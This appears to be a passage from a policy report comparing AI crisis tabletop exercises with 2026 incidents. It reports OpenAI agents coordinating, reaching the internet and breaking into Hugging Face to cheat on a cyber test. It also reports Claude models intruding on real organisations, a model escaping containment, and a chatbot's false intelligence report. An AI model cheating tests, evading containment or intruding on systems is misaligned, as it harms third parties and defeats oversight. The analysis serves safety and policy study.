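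The Cygnus tracking table records one possible success. After the exercise, the environment department worked with water companies to refine their plans for staff absence, and by June 2020 the companies had seen no significant disruption directly linked to COVID-19. But Cygnus had found that the companies' plans were already well developed, so they might have managed just as well without the extra work. The department was also reporting on its own sector.

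Researchers could reduce this bias by starting with a complete list of exercises, such as GAO's 74, and following every lesson whether or not a disaster came. They could also compare the weaknesses officials had fixed with those they hadn't within the same disaster. They would still need to account for how hard each weakness was to fix. For example, officials finished a draft bill but left social care unsolved, and social care would probably have been the harder problem in a pandemic whatever they had rehearsed.

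## Have real AI incidents gone the way the exercises suggested?

No government appears to have faced an AI emergency on the scale of Robot Insurgency, so no real disaster has tested the AI exercises the way Katrina and COVID-19 tested earlier ones. But in 2026 several smaller incidents involved problems that players had discussed. AI models under test broke into other organisations' networks, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, and American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. The public accounts mention no deaths, and much of the official response is secret. The incidents can therefore show that a problem exists, but they are poor evidence of how a cabinet would handle it in a catastrophe.

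### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first of these incidents to 12 May, when an AI agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal server, although they were supposed to work alone. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. One OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage on the server in early July did not know about the notes or understand their importance. Staff closed some security holes and rebuilt the server, but agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the day the work was finished.

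By then the agents were taking a test of how well they could attack software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these pooled their discoveries and looked for answers elsewhere. On 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

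The real agents differed from RAND's scripted ones in ways that matter for exercise designers. They were trying to cheat on a test, and investigators could read this motive in their written reasoning. Some refused to take part, and one that had hesitated went ahead after another agent wrote "GO", so they did not behave as a single opponent. Real agents also seem to accept instructions from strangers too readily, which defenders might use to slow them down and criminals might use to recruit them. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions.

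### Three intrusions in Anthropic's records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day, it had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident was in April.

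The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, left the machines connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it mostly treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly warns that there are too few cases to conclude much from this difference.

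Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the intrusion. In early August Meta disclosed a similar incident, also after an outside testing company had set up a test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

### Washington's response

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House unveiled a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) lists the bill among several calls for regulation, along with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt AI development. Congress does not seem to have passed either.

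Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that the White House was developing safety measures with the companies in secret, and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The lawmakers' criticism resembles Peter Huang's complaint, after the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, that no plan or manual existed. But the secret measures could include a plan that the lawmakers had not seen.

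In late September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). But Trump considered fears about AI overblown and told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". AI executives were due to meet him in Washington on 29 September.

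RAND expected crises to drive AI policy. So far the incidents have led companies to change their own rules within weeks, but they don't appear to have changed federal law. They may have been too small to be the kind of crisis RAND had in mind.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The largest planned training run remained on hold.

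The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The second pause lasted from that day to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The public learned of it only around 25 September, shortly after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents from the summer, in which agents gathering information from federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. One took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere. As far as Condon could establish, the agents disclosed no nonpublic information, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies.

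On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI could make this decision without a minister or a statute, whereas players in the exercises were usually trying to get a company to act.

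### A Chinese ship and a false report

The incident with the most obvious potential for war involved a false intelligence report for which the US military had used AI, not an AI agent escaping. The report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and concerned a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it.

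An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the military's standard format, which made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence.

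Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found the error, according to extracts from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

The sources were anonymous, and there is little official information to check their account against. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the report "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted to a boarding. Biddle goes further and argues that the episode could have led to human extinction, but that would have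 required many more bad decisions by both governments. Biddle argues more persuasively that the case received too little attention compared with fears of rogue AI, since military aircraft had already taken off.

### How the players' findings held up

The table compares these events with six findings from the American and European exercises. "Borne out" means that the same problem appeared in a real incident, even if the incident did not confirm the rest of the scenario.

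| What players found | What happened in 2026 | Result | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes too long to establish who is behind an attack | OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face nine days after the break-in; Anthropic took about three months to find its first case | Borne out | Wider monitoring at OpenAI; no published account of a faster government team |
| Nobody has agreed when a run of incidents becomes a crisis | OpenAI staff handled an early sign as a server problem | Borne out in a company, untested in a cabinet | A pause rule at OpenAI; no published US government threshold |
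| Governments depend on what developers tell them | Victims and the public waited for the companies' accounts | Borne out | Some outside investigators, mostly working with the developer's consent |
| Government may be unable to order a shutdown | The companies stopped their own models | Untested | A faster stop system at OpenAI; a kill-switch bill |
| Washington needs a back channel to Beijing | No public evidence that anyone needed one for these incidents | Untested | An agreement to share information |
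| Once agents are loose, an effective response may be nearly impossible | Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI stopped the test runs | Contradicted, on a small scale | Defenders who already use AI |

Some of these results are weak evidence for or against the exercises. Investigators often need days or weeks to trace an ordinary cyberattack, so almost any serious intrusion in 2026 would have supported the first finding. The contradiction in the last row is limited because OpenAI could stop the agents, which depended on models running on its own computers, whereas the agents in RAND's exercise had spread through networks worldwide.

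Hugging Face recognised that its intruder was an AI agent before anyone established whose it was, and there is no public sign that the US government blamed a foreign government in the meantime. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and a hospital might not recognise an AI agent so quickly. The organisations whose systems Claude entered did not notice the intrusion.

The companies could also have shortened the delays by looking sooner, without the new analytical capacity players asked for. Anthropic found all three of its cases within a day of starting to look. OpenAI already had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Monitoring also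 takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it covers, so companies under competitive pressure may be tempted to leave gaps.

Developers' records will not help if criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines, so the government would still need the independent way to trace agents that RAND's players wanted. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to become comparably capable soon.

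The lack of an agreed threshold can matter even inside one company, as it did in OpenAI's early July outage. Different people had different pieces of evidence, and the leaders responding to the outage did not know that the agents were communicating.

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system identifying a concern, so about an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets the deadlines. A government could not copy this rule directly, because disconnecting a commercial data centre might cut off hospitals, whereas pausing a test inconveniences researchers. But it could require ministers to convene unless officials can show within a few hours that there is no need.

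**Developers' information.** OpenAI's first public account left out facts that would have changed how outsiders judged the incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. A week later it added that agents had used four accounts on other services. It did not reveal until 26 August that a team had seen warning signs in May. The company may not have understood those signs in July, but a minister relying on the first statement would have thought OpenAI's monitoring worked better than it did.

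Hugging Face published its own 23-page report in late July, while researchers and executives were still pressing OpenAI for its account (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders would have known much less if Hugging Face, the victim, had been unwilling or unable to investigate. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own report. Their work is an improvement on a developer assessing itself, but a government would want access that did not depend on the company's invitation.

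Independent evaluation before release would not necessarily have helped. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the break-in, were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations. But the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the testing capacity that European players requested would have to cover models still inside the laboratory. Outsiders can occasionally learn something without access to the laboratory. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

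The companies were also more forthcoming than some exercises suggested. Anthropic announced intrusions that the victims had not detected, even though doing so was bound to bring bad publicity. This is some evidence against the worry, raised after CISA's exercise, that companies would stay silent, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody can count the incidents that companies didn't disclose.

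**Shutdown.** Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI began ending its runs on 19 July. Neither company appears to have needed a government order, so the incidents did not show whether a President could force an unwilling company to stop, which was closer to the players' concern.

OpenAI has since made its own controls faster. It trains its most advanced models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These controls are useful, particularly after the failure in September, but they cover only OpenAI's own systems. There seems to be nothing like the targeted shutdown that RAND's players wanted, which would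 work across machines belonging to many companies.

A fast switch also doesn't settle who should decide to use it or when it is safe to restart. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on both. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning should continue without written safety documentation, though it treats a full safety case as an aspiration. The proposal resembles what Cibralic and colleagues recommended to the most advanced developers. Outside experts will need to see some of these documents to judge whether the documents would ever lead the company to stop.

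**Beijing.** Trump and Xi's agreement may be the start of the back channel that Robot Insurgency's players wanted, but a promise to share information falls short of having a named official who can be reached at night and has the authority to speak for the government. The two governments could test the channel by sending each other harmless messages at unannounced hours and measuring how long a useful reply takes.

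Such a channel might not have prevented the ship incident, because a military that believed a ship was carrying nuclear components would be unlikely to warn its owners before boarding. The channel would have been more useful afterwards, if the boarding had gone ahead and Washington had needed to explain its mistake. Stopping the operation before the boarding required someone to check the evidence.

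### An error that exercises had not rehearsed

No published exercise seems to have started with an analyst's ordinary use of a chatbot. The closest scenarios involved ambiguous intelligence in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, corrupted logistics data in Red Kraken and a misfiring weapon in Lamparth and colleagues' game. In the ship case, the government's own staff introduced the error into the information that commanders used to make decisions. Neither an enemy nor a faulty weapon caused it.

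The usual rules of a tabletop exercise make it hard to rehearse spotting false reports. Players agree to accept events as presented, so they practice responding to reports but have little reason to check whether the reports are true.

Research had already given reason to expect this kind of error. In March Defense One (2026) described work at Wharton, a business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The research suggests that better chatbots alone would not solve the problem, though it does not show that the analyst behaved this way. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, and had no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

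A designer could rehearse the ship case without simulating any advanced AI. Players would receive a report in the usual format and have 40 minutes to decide whether to board. The facilitator would hold the underlying evidence, which did not support the report, and give it to anyone who asked. An observer would note who asked, and whether they asked before or after recommending the operation. Half the groups could get a version disclosing that the analyst had used a chatbot. If the disclosure made little difference, commanders would have good reason to require a second analyst to check the underlying evidence before any aircraft took off.
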